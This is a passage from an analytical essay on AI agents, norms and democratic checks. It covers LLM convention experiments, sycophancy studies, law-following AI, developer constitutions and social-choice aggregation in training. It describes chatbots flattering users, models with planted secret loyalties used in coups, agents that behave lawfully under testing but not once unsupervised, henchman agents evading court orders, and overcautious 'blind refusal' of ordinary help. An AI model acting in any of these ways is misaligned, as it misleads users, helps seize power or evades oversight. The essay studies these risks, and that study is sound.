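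The statistics also treat the participants as independent, although they played in about 80 groups and influenced one another, so the real margin of error is probably wider. (The programmed player followed a fixed rule and involved no language model, so the result doesn't depend on which models were current.)

The most direct evidence of spillover between people comes from a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a task that required them to give way to each other. Automatic steering made them less likely to return each other's concessions, and the effect continued after the researchers switched it off. Something similar might happen to a purchasing department that uses AI agents for a few years and then takes the work back. Yasseri and colleagues, who also describe the experiment, avoid calling such an effect a change of norm. A habit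 that outlasts the machine becomes a norm only if people come to expect it of one another and reinforce it, and establishing that would take longer studies.

### Conventions among language models

Agents that deal mostly with other agents may develop their own customs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), using groups of 24 agents running on the same model. The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five games, and the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

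Groups of agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and with every model except Llama 2 they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter. Some groups developed a bias that their members lacked. When the choice was only between Q and M, a single agent with no history picked each about equally often, but the groups clearly preferred one of them, which testing agents one at a time would have missed.

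The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to convert the rest. In similar experiments with people, the threshold is around 25%. For the models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. At 2%, one such agent was enough to convert a group of 48. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

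A normative social order requires a shared standard that its members sustain. The result suggests that agents can agree on one without central direction, and that how firmly they hold it depends on details that an outsider would find hard to predict. Someone who wanted to shift agents' idea of which suppliers are respectable might need very few accounts. But agreeing on a letter is much easier than sustaining a norm, because no agent gains by using the wrong letter and there is nothing to punish. The models are also several generations old. A more recent preprint by De Marzo and colleagues, which Yasseri and colleagues cite, reports that conformity can lead a group of agents into misaligned behaviour even if each one is aligned on its own.

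### Flattery and apologies

Criticism is the most common form of third-party punishment, but it does little good if the offender can go straight to a chatbot and hear that they did nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how such reassurance affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

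Researchers compared flattering replies with critical ones in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone of the reply | +62% | −28% |
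| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had flattered. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence. They also rated flattery as better advice and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back for more advice, so a company that trains its chatbot to please users will tend to produce one that flatters them.

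The experiments had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate the harm done by flattery from the good done by criticism. The experiments also measured intentions just after a single conversation. Which models flatter, and how much, may have changed since, but the effect of flattery on people doesn't depend on which model produces it.

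Of the experiments here, these come closest to testing whether AI changes how people respond to one another's disapproval, which the first premise relies on. But they concern private norms about how to treat a friend or a partner. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can make a politician's supporters feel better about ignoring a court in the same way, though it's easy to see how one might.

### Testing a democratic norm

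None of these studies followed a democratic norm over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) shows part of the method for doing so. The researchers asked people what they considered acceptable before and after using chatbots. Participants became more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from a chatbot, and the largest increase was for sharing intimate information with one. But these are opinions about chatbots, and testing the fourth premise requires observing behaviour.

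A study of that premise could use small online markets that run for several weeks, each with ten buyers and sellers. To make the norm a democratic one, the participants would elect a referee and vote on the rules. The referee would rule on disputes but have no power to enforce anything, and buyers could respond to a seller who ignored a ruling only by going elsewhere. The researchers would assign whole markets at random, since norms belong to groups, to one of four arrangements:

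- All the buyers are people.
- AI agents that ignore the referee's rulings replace a third of the buyers.
- AI agents that leave any seller who defies a ruling replace a third of the buyers.
- People whom the researchers pay to ignore the rulings replace a third of the buyers.

The last group would show whether any damage comes from AI itself or just from having fewer buyers who care. The researchers would record how often sellers obey rulings, how often the remaining buyers leave sellers who don't, and what each buyer expects the others to do. Then they would replace the agents with ordinary buyers and watch for a few more weeks to see whether the old habits return. With 50 markets in each arrangement, the experiment would need a little under 2,000 people at the start, fewer than Cheng and colleagues recruited.

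If the remaining buyers became more tolerant in markets with indifferent agents, that would be the first direct support for the fourth premise. If they kept leaving at the same rate, people's own norms would have held, even if sellers defied the referee more often.

Outside the laboratory, researchers could use court records. Companies are adopting purchasing agents at different times, so researchers should be able to compare how promptly suppliers pay small claims judgments before and after their main customers switch. Early adopters may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their suppliers, so the results would be harder to interpret than the experiment's.

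## When agents should refuse orders that break democratic limits

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. Someone has to arrest the opposition leader, stop pension payments or guard the television station, and any of these people can refuse, stall or do the job badly. In the dishonesty experiments, people were much less willing than GPT-4 to do as they were told. An employer might see this as unreliability, but in government it limits what a ruler can do. The fifth premise of Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's argument is that agents that take over such jobs will sometimes have to refuse too.

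### What obedience removes

Officials who are each unlikely to refuse an unlawful order can still be likely to stop it together. Suppose an order has to pass through ten officials, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 11% of the time. If agents that always obey replace eight of them, it gets through 64% of the time, even though the other two officials are as likely to refuse as before. Real officials influence one another, and a ruler can sack those who refuse, but sacking people takes time, attracts attention and requires willing replacements.

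Lazar and Cuéllar compare a government run by obedient agents to an exoskeleton worn by its leader. But they think that, with proper safeguards, a more capable bureaucracy would also help citizens get the policies they voted for, so they don't conclude that government should stay inefficient.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty that ordinary tests don't reveal. Or a small group could gain sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Training agents to refuse unlawful orders would help against the head of government. It would do little about a secret loyalty unless outsiders could inspect how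 developers had trained the model, and a group that controlled the best systems could train them to stop refusing.

The check can weaken without anyone plotting against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and clerks. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in schools because they needed educated workers, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and its owners paid most of the tax, other states could come to resemble oil states. Elections would continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring voters. Governments would also have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI, such as saving money, keeping up with rival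 countries and avoiding staff who challenge orders out of personal conviction.

Refusal alone can't solve this problem. Agents that refused every illegal order would still replace taxpayers and clerks, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could change the law. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption could fail, because AI companies also depend on working courts, power grids and markets, and a society whose institutions were failing might not be able to keep improving its AI. A government's need for its citizens also isn't the only thing that sustains democracy. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

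### Agents that are loyal within the law

The most detailed proposal for agents that refuse orders is *Law-Following AI*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025). The paper contrasts two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" avoids crimes that would get its principal into trouble but commits those it expects to get away with. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

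The henchman resembles the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man," who cares only about what the courts will do to him. The law-following agent behaves like someone with what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, treating a rule as a reason to act whether or not anyone will enforce it. Philosophers disagree about whether software can really accept a rule, but this proposal only requires the agent to act as if it did.

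O'Keefe and colleagues show why fear of punishment isn't enough with the example of a prisoner who will go blind without daily medicine. The warden, angry at a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to withhold it. In an American state that can't be sued, the prisoner can still sue the warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note, the prisoner has nobody to sue. The agent isn't a "person" under the relevant statute, the pharmacy staff acted in good faith, and there is no claim against a warden for the state to cover.

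O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and require developers to design agents that keep those duties. Programmers wouldn't have to translate statutes into code, since language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. The duties would be about as broad as those that bind people. Agents might not have to obey every law, but the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law matter most. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, which would have to demonstrate that they follow the law before a government could deploy them. They are wary of banning AI from government because citizens would lose the benefits, rival states might use it anyway, and regulators may need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI.

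Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds existing legal models for giving duties to something that isn't a full legal person, but doubts that developers can make agents keep obeying the law. An agent may follow the law during testing and break it once supervision weakens. This is a serious problem for a scheme that depends on testing before deployment, and one reason to keep checking agents afterwards.

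### A court order and a benefits cut

Suppose a national welfare office pays housing benefit through an AI agent. An official tells the agent to stop payments to one district, which has just elected the official's opponents. A court has already forbidden the cut.

If the ruling is clear and in force, a law-following agent keeps paying, tells the official why and records the exchange. An AI henchman looks for a way to stop payments without formally cutting them. It might ask every claimant in the district to prove their identity again and let payments lapse while the forms pile up. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a court can order a principal to restrain its agent, but an agent that cares only about protecting its principal will look for ways around the order that carry no risk of punishment. A law-following agent therefore has to consider the ruling's purpose as well as its literal terms.

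The official may reply that a higher court has suspended the ruling. The agent should check the court's records, because a suspended ruling would no longer be a reason to refuse the order. If it can't find out in time, it should keep paying and ask, because a week of payments costs the state a little money, while a family that misses its rent may lose its home.

The decision is harder if the court has forbidden the office to reduce payments and the official orders the agent to accept no new claims. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but an eccentric reading would then affect thousands of people at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would decide, which ties its judgment to a human authority. American federal judges do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would rule. The agent's forecast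 has to leave out some things that might influence the result, such as the chance of bribing the judge or getting a presidential pardon. The method is less useful for the many rules that bind governments but rarely come before a court. In this example there is already a case, so the welfare office's lawyers can ask the judge whether the ruling covers new claims.

Government lawyers might also announce that the judge had no power to make the ruling. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents that refused to follow one would intrude on that authority. When a court has ruled against the government, it seems the agent should treat the ruling as binding until a higher court lifts it, because a ruling would have no force if the government could cancel it by disagreeing. Where no court has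 ruled, the official interpretation deserves much more weight.

Deferring to courts also gives judges more power. One judge's mistake could change the behavior of every government AI agent overnight, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about agents to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that strict obedience causes problems too. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and legislators may have written some rules assuming that officials would enforce them only occasionally.

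Finally, suppose the government has packed the courts, as Law and Justice began to do in Poland, and the new judges lift the ruling. A law-following agent would then cut the payments. Similarly, an agent that followed state law in Mississippi in 1900 would have turned Black voters away from the polls. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect and argue only that no other single source of values has more legitimacy in a republic. Their proposal protects people much less from officials who have gained control of the law than from officials who break it.

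### What the developers ask of their models

Some developers want their models to have grounds for refusing that go beyond the law. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, draws on the same history of reluctant subordinates. People who wanted to seize power have needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of those others. Just as a soldier can decline to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee can refuse to break competition law, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

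To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider how the person is gaining it, whether the power will remain subject to checks such as courts, elections and a free press, and whether the person is acting openly. Winning votes or selling a better product is a fair way to gain power, while fraud, coercion and evading constitutional limits are not. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do. In less extreme cases, Claude has to weigh the risk of illegitimate power against its other values.

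In the version with the packed court, Claude has a reason to refuse that a law-following agent lacks. The official is punishing a district for its vote, and the government has disabled the court that would have stopped it. But the absolute prohibition on helping to seize a country probably doesn't cover cutting one district's housing benefit, so Claude would have to use its judgment. Elected governments are entitled to make harsh cuts, and the official will probably offer a budgetary reason, so Claude could easily refuse the order in one conversation and carry it out in another.

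OpenAI has been more reluctant to have its models judge such things. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company's explanation of its rules for model behaviour, describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, which models shouldn't pursue independently. Models instead follow a chain of command made up of those rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

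In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and another is human agency. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and an instruction is normally the best evidence of what someone wants. In the benefits case, faithfulness to the official's intent favours making the cut. Concern for human agency could favour either side, since elected officials should be able to govern and claimants should be able to vote without losing their homes. The court's ruling would probably settle the original case. The packed-court case is harder for this approach, because a model would have to base its refusal on the likely harm or on one of OpenAI's limits.

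### Who decides, and who can overrule a refusal

One objection is that AI companies should not be the ones to decide which uses of power are legitimate. Askell and Carlsmith, two philosophers at Anthropic, wrote much of Claude's constitution, and no voter chose them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is much too early for Anthropic to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have ever faced. Keeping it easy to amend makes sense for correcting mistakes, but a rule that a company can rewrite whenever it likes offers little protection against that company.

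O'Keefe and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the law. When Google's image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, many people concluded that the company had built its employees' politics into the product. Statutes at least come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle arguments about what they mean. But the law is most open to abuse in the situation where refusals matter most. A compromise would be for agents to follow the law in general and also refuse a short list of acts that people of very different politics could agree to rule out, such as helping to cancel an election or to punish people for how they voted. Whether a public body rather than a company should write that list is a separate question, but the choice matters less if the list is short.

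Critics also worry that a machine that can refuse has a veto but answers to no one. The best reply is that refusing differs from resisting. When the agent declines to cut the benefits, the official can still ask a person to do it. That person can be identified and questioned in court, and can also refuse, so the agent's refusal restores the check that automation removed. The check returns only if the office still employs people who know how to make the payments.

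Refusal also fails if the official can switch to another model. If ten models are available and each independently refuses the order 90% of the time, the chance that at least one obeys is about 65%. Refusals built in by one conscientious company therefore protect much less than a rule about which agents a government may use.

The risk that refusals become a veto over elected government is more serious when one model runs an entire ministry. A model's mistaken refusal could stop every payment the ministry makes, whereas a clerk's would delay one file. If an elected government lawfully closes an agency, AI agents should carry out the decision, whatever the developer's employees think of it. This argues for keeping the grounds for refusal narrow, requiring agents to explain their refusals, and letting people overrule them quickly. It also argues against letting agents refuse based on their general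 view of what is good for the country.

People need to be able to correct AI systems that turn out to have bad values, so Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate oversight over even its other ethical commitments. Claude may decline a task and say so, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape retraining. If the people in charge of it appear to be engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive. In the benefits case, the agent shouldn't lock the official out of the system or secretly send the district extra money.

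A model that accepts correction is safer when its own judgment is wrong. But whoever controls its training, including someone planning a coup, can remove its refusals. People who mainly fear AI systems with bad values should accept this risk, though it will seem high to those who mainly fear corrupt officials. Giving models a right to resist retraining would reduce the risk, but it would be dangerous because a mistaken model would use the same right. It would be better to spread control over training among several people, keep records of every change and let outsiders inspect them.

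### Blind refusal

Training models to respect rules can also make them unhelpful to people subject to bad rules. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar calls this "blind refusal". He and his colleagues argue that teaching models to follow their own rules also leads them to press users to obey the rules imposed on them, even if those rules are unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to do so. Before the study, Lazar asked two AI systems to help him find people who had asked on internet forums how to get round such rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, refused. Claude was reluctant and explained its concerns, but agreed to help after he answered them. This informal comparison dates from around the end of 2025, so it may not describe current models.

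In the benefits case, a tenant in the punished district might ask her own agent how to avoid losing her payments to the new identity check. An agent that refuses blindly would tell her to follow the official procedure. Meanwhile, the welfare office's agent might send out the demands without hesitation because each one looks like routine administration. The agents would then be refusing the person with the least power, contrary to the fifth premise.

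The problem with a more lenient agent is that most people who want to break a rule can explain why it is unfair. A landlord evading tax may be just as sincere as the tenant. But an agent can do a lot without deciding whether the rule is just. It can tell the tenant about deadlines, exemptions, appeals and free legal advice, and point out that a court has forbidden the cut. It can also hold an official using public power to a stricter standard than a private person who risks only her own benefits.

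An agent can't answer every request this way. Someone organising a sit-in at a segregated lunch counter in 1960 wanted to break a rule openly and accept the arrest. An agent that helped only with lawful plans would have refused, and an agent that helped anyone with a sincere objection would also have helped the Citizens' Councils defy court rulings against segregated schools. Like Hadfield and her co-authors, Lazar doubts that fixed rules can be enough, and wants models that can recognise and weigh the reasons on each side.

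## Aligning AI to individual preferences

A tenant who may lose her housing benefit needs an agent that is on her side. Preference alignment, which means making an AI do what individual people want, would give her one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this approach and defines two forms of it. In the personal form, an AI aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. In the aggregated form, it does the same for the combined preferences of several people. Both definitions apply regardless of where the preferences came from or whether they are good.

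A preference here is a ranking of possible outcomes. If a person's rankings are consistent enough, a utility function can represent them by giving each outcome a number. The agent then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. It can learn the utilities by watching what the person chooses. In the most common model, someone picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *d* is how much more A is worth to them and *β* is how reliably they choose what they want. If *d* is 1, they pick A 73% of the time when *β* is 1 and 95% when *β* is 3.

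This model treats mistakes as random, but people also err in predictable ways, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities. Choices alone can't even show whether a person wants something or its opposite, because someone who pursues a goal sensibly would make the same choices as someone who wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible. The second explanation is implausible, but ruling it out requires assumptions about people that don't come from their choices.

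### The loyal personal agent

Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, distinguish an agent's capability from its "agentiality", meaning how far it has the user's authority to represent them and does so faithfully. A capable shopping agent can still put a seller's interests ahead of the user's. Suppose a user asks for a toaster under $50, and the company running the agent has secretly told it to favour a partner's brand. The agent buys the partner's $45 toaster when an equally good one costs $30. The purchase meets the user's instructions, but *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that agency law, the law about people who act for others, counts this kind of disloyalty as a harm.

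The political argument for loyal agents is that nobody can legitimately set the values of everyone else's agents. Reisman and Whitt draw mainly on social media, where years of fighting over content moderation have convinced them that central control by developers is illegitimate and perhaps impossible. Because society consists of many overlapping communities that disagree, Reisman and Whitt would let people choose their own agents and connect them through open standards, so that a customer can tell a company "Have your AI call my AI". They expect a broader alignment to emerge as the agents negotiate.

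Democracies already protect people from one another's values in a similar way. Most Americans are Christians and have a great deal of say over who holds office, but they can't make anyone else go to church. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley calls this pluralist democracy and contrasts it with a homogenising kind, which aims to discover the true values. A model that expresses the same opinions to a hundred million users looks more like the homogenising kind, even if its developer means well.

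Loyal agents would also be harder for a government to capture. When the packed court lifts the ruling that protected the tenant's benefits, a loyal agent would look for an exemption, an appeal or a lawyer, while an agent that strictly follows the law would have little reason to help her resist.

Reisman and Whitt admit that companies may not want to build agents that answer to the user, because an agent that serves the platform earns more. A shop can also refuse to deal with a shopper's agent, as Amazon has done with Meta's. Reisman and Whitt want public policy to protect people's right to use agents that answer to them and work with any service.

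More recent defenders of loyalty model it on the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a lawyer or trustee who is legally required to put another person's interests first, instead of on doing whatever the user asks. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies four fiduciary duties (loyalty, care, good faith and candour) to the companies that develop assistants. Developers would have to limit their use of engagement targets, watch for harm across all their users, tell users about important changes and accept limits on who may revise the system. They could breach these duties even if no user came to harm, just as a trustee who secretly trades with the trust does wrong even when the price is fair. A company with a conflict of interest would have to eliminate it, neutralise it or stop providing the service. Training an assistant to keep users coming back can create such a conflict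 by rewarding flattery, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues wanted to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

A duty to serve people's interests could make agents bossy. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that refuses to recommend the best vape because vaping is unhealthy. The paper argues that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority, so the agent should offer guidance and leave the choice to the user. This seems right for vaping, where the user bears most of the risk, but it is less helpful when the user's choice mainly affects other people.

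### Agents that speak for citizens

If agents can represent people in shops, they might represent them in politics too. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, observes that local government decisions affect many people who don't have time to attend hearings. An agent that knew its user's preferences could attend and speak on the user's behalf. Such agents could do the same in state and federal lawmaking, so people would depend less on elected representatives, who have to guess what the public wants between elections. Caputo doubts that AI should replace human participation entirely, but thinks there would be large benefits even if agents only told people which proposals mattered to them.

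In *Democracy Needs AI That Listens*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, introduced an essay written entirely by Tang's own AI agent. In Japan, citizens already tell the party Team Mirai about problems through a chatbot, and the party turns these conversations into law, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). Page suggests that a citizen's agent could instead compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their earlier statements.

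Speaking for someone is harder than checking facts for them, because people often have no opinion yet. Our tenant may care a lot about rents but never have thought about whether a nearby street should become one-way. Her agent could guess her view from what else it knows about her, but the council would then mistake a prediction for her opinion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises AI engineers for favouring the efficient aggregation of "preformed beliefs". People form many of their political opinions while arguing, and they miss that chance when an agent attends in their place. Caputo's modest version avoids this problem because the agent tells the tenant that the hearing is on Thursday and explains what is at stake, then leaves her to decide whether she has anything to say.

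### Five thousand comments

Suppose a user who opposes a new air-quality rule tells an agent to send the regulator 5,000 differently worded comments, each written as if by a different citizen.

California may have had a similar case. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates the air for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the proposal. A consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, to deliver them, according to Canary Media's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*. The agency grew suspicious, and its cybersecurity team asked a few of the apparent senders whether they had sent or authorised the messages.

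Accounts of the campaign differ. Government Technology quotes CiviClick's chief executive as saying that the firm contacted over half a million people in the region, which would mean that about one in 25 responded. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) says the platform generated the comments, while Planning Magazine says AI may have helped. The 7–5 vote also doesn't show what persuaded the majority.

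The invented case is simpler because the user is plainly lying. An agent that only maximises its user's preferences will send the comments, since the instruction is clear and more information wouldn't change the user's mind. Its only reason not to would be the risk of the user getting caught. If 700 of the 1,000 residents who had already written in supported the rule, the campaign would reduce apparent support from 70% to about 12%.

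Defenders of loyal agents have two good replies. First, *AI Agents and the Law* recommends loyalty to the principal except where an action would break the law, and pretending to be 5,000 real people may well be illegal. Second, loyalty doesn't justify violating other people's rights. The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe refuses to harm others directly, and each of those 1,000 residents is harmed by losing most of their influence. Lawyers work under similar limits. They may not forge evidence for a client, but they can still be loyal to that client.

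These replies deal with the fake citizens, but they are less useful if the citizens are real. Suppose the agent finds 5,000 people who dislike the rule, gets their permission, and writes a different comment for each. Nobody has lied or lost a right, yet the regulator receives just as many comments. If everybody's agent commented on every proposal, as Caputo's larger scheme might encourage, officials could easily misread what the public wants, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn. A community might develop a norm against commenting in this way, for example that people should at least read what they sign. A purely loyal agent would have no reason to respect that norm when doing so put its user at a disadvantage.

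A defender could answer that regulators should stop counting comments and judge the arguments in them. That would remove most of the reason for mass commenting, but regulators would still need another way to find out how many people hold a view.

### Combining many people's judgements

Developers have a similar problem when they train one model on the ratings of many people who disagree. The classic argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person, and the AI, maximises expected utility, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

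*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Harsanyi thought people's preferences should be weighted equally when they are added together, because a person who didn't know whose life they would lead should treat each life as equally likely to be theirs. But adding preferences requires numbers that are comparable between people, and ratings usually record only which of two answers someone preferred.

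When raters only rank options, the majority's preferences can contradict each other. In this invented example, three raters judge what a purchasing agent should do about a supplier that has lost a tax case and is appealing the ruling.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop the supplier | Send a warning | Carry on as before |
| 2 | Send a warning | Carry on as before | Drop the supplier |
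| 3 | Carry on as before | Drop the supplier | Send a warning |

Each ranking makes sense on its own. Rater 3, for example, thinks a warning achieves nothing, so the retailer should either trust the supplier or drop it. But two of the three raters prefer dropping the supplier to warning it, two prefer warning it to carrying on, and two prefer carrying on to dropping it. Whatever the agent does, a majority would rather it did something else. If the raters vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the option left for the second vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

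Economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. He showed that a method must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, if it works for every set of individual rankings, always gives a consistent overall ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two. In practice, voting rules give up the last condition.

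Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A-B-C, four A-C-B, nine B-C-A, four C-A-B and two C-B-A.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second. A gets 20, B 24 and C 25. | C |
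| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 to 11. | A |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Drop the narrowest, A over B. | B |

Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences and judgements. They want developers to justify who gives feedback on AI systems, what form it takes and how they combine it. Developers have often recruited raters through online platforms for casual work, but they could instead choose a representative sample of the people a system affects, much as organisers select citizens' assemblies, or let those people elect raters. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make systems fairer, better informed and easier for the public to accept.

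Training applies a voting rule even if the developer doesn't choose one. The developer usually fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one to the other, using the same formula as for A and B above with *β* set to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank answers exactly as the Borda rule would. An answer ranks highly if people on average prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that everybody finds acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which critics say leads to blandness. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule to Copeland, where answers are ranked by how many head-to-head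 votes they win.

In the example with three raters, every option gets the same Borda score, so the reward model gives them all the same reward. Training then leaves the model as likely to drop the supplier as it was before the ratings. That likelihood comes from the text on which the developer first trained the model, and none of the raters chose that text.

Borda's rule can also pick a different winner when a paraphrase of an existing answer is added. Suppose 60 of 100 raters think a retailer should pay a court judgment at once, and 40 think it should wait. Paying wins. Now add a clumsier version of the answer that recommends waiting, and suppose all 100 raters rank it just below the original. Paying wins 60 comparisons against each version of waiting, for a total of 120. The original answer to wait wins 40 against paying and 100 against its clumsier version, for a total of 140. Waiting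 is now ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about the judgment. Language models make this weakness worse because they produce many paraphrases, so the outcome can depend on how many versions of an answer happen to be in the data.

Some proposed fixes require that adding a near-copy of an option barely change the other options' scores. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single score and optimises directly on the comparisons. For the three raters, the natural balance would be to choose each option a third of the time, so that no alternative has a majority over that mix. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varied answers can be fair when people ask a chatbot about a controversial question. But choosing at random would be a poor result for an agent that handles suppliers, because two firms in the same position would get different treatment by chance.

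No voting rule can correct for raters who share a blind spot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, training on a simple majority will build that insensitivity into the system. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by the harm, or sometimes giving one group a veto. Either approach requires a judgement about who deserves protection, which can't come from adding up preferences.

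### Preferences that change

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with an AI, so an AI that satisfies those preferences may just have taught people to want what it supplies. Suppose an agent selects news for someone who follows both football and local politics. Football stories are easier to choose well, so the agent shows more of them. After a year the person hardly reads about the council but is very pleased with the service, so a measure of satisfaction would count the agent as successful.

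Defenders of aligning AI to preferences can reply that an agent should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought harder, which would rule out some manipulation. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that preferences can't tell us what counts as full information or which conditions distort a choice, so this approach relies on values that preferences don't supply. It also doesn't cover people whose preferences change without their learning anything new, for example when they take up a different way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no obvious way to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes of this kind.

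Preferences are also incomplete. Someone may be unable to choose between a cheap supplier and one with a better labour record. If they valued the two equally, a $10 discount from either would settle the choice. Often it wouldn't, so no single pair of numbers can represent how they value the suppliers. An agent that relies on a utility function has to make up a ranking. An agent that explains the difference and asks the person to choose does better, but a retailer with thousands of suppliers uses an agent partly to avoid making such choices itself.

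### Loyal agents, bad results

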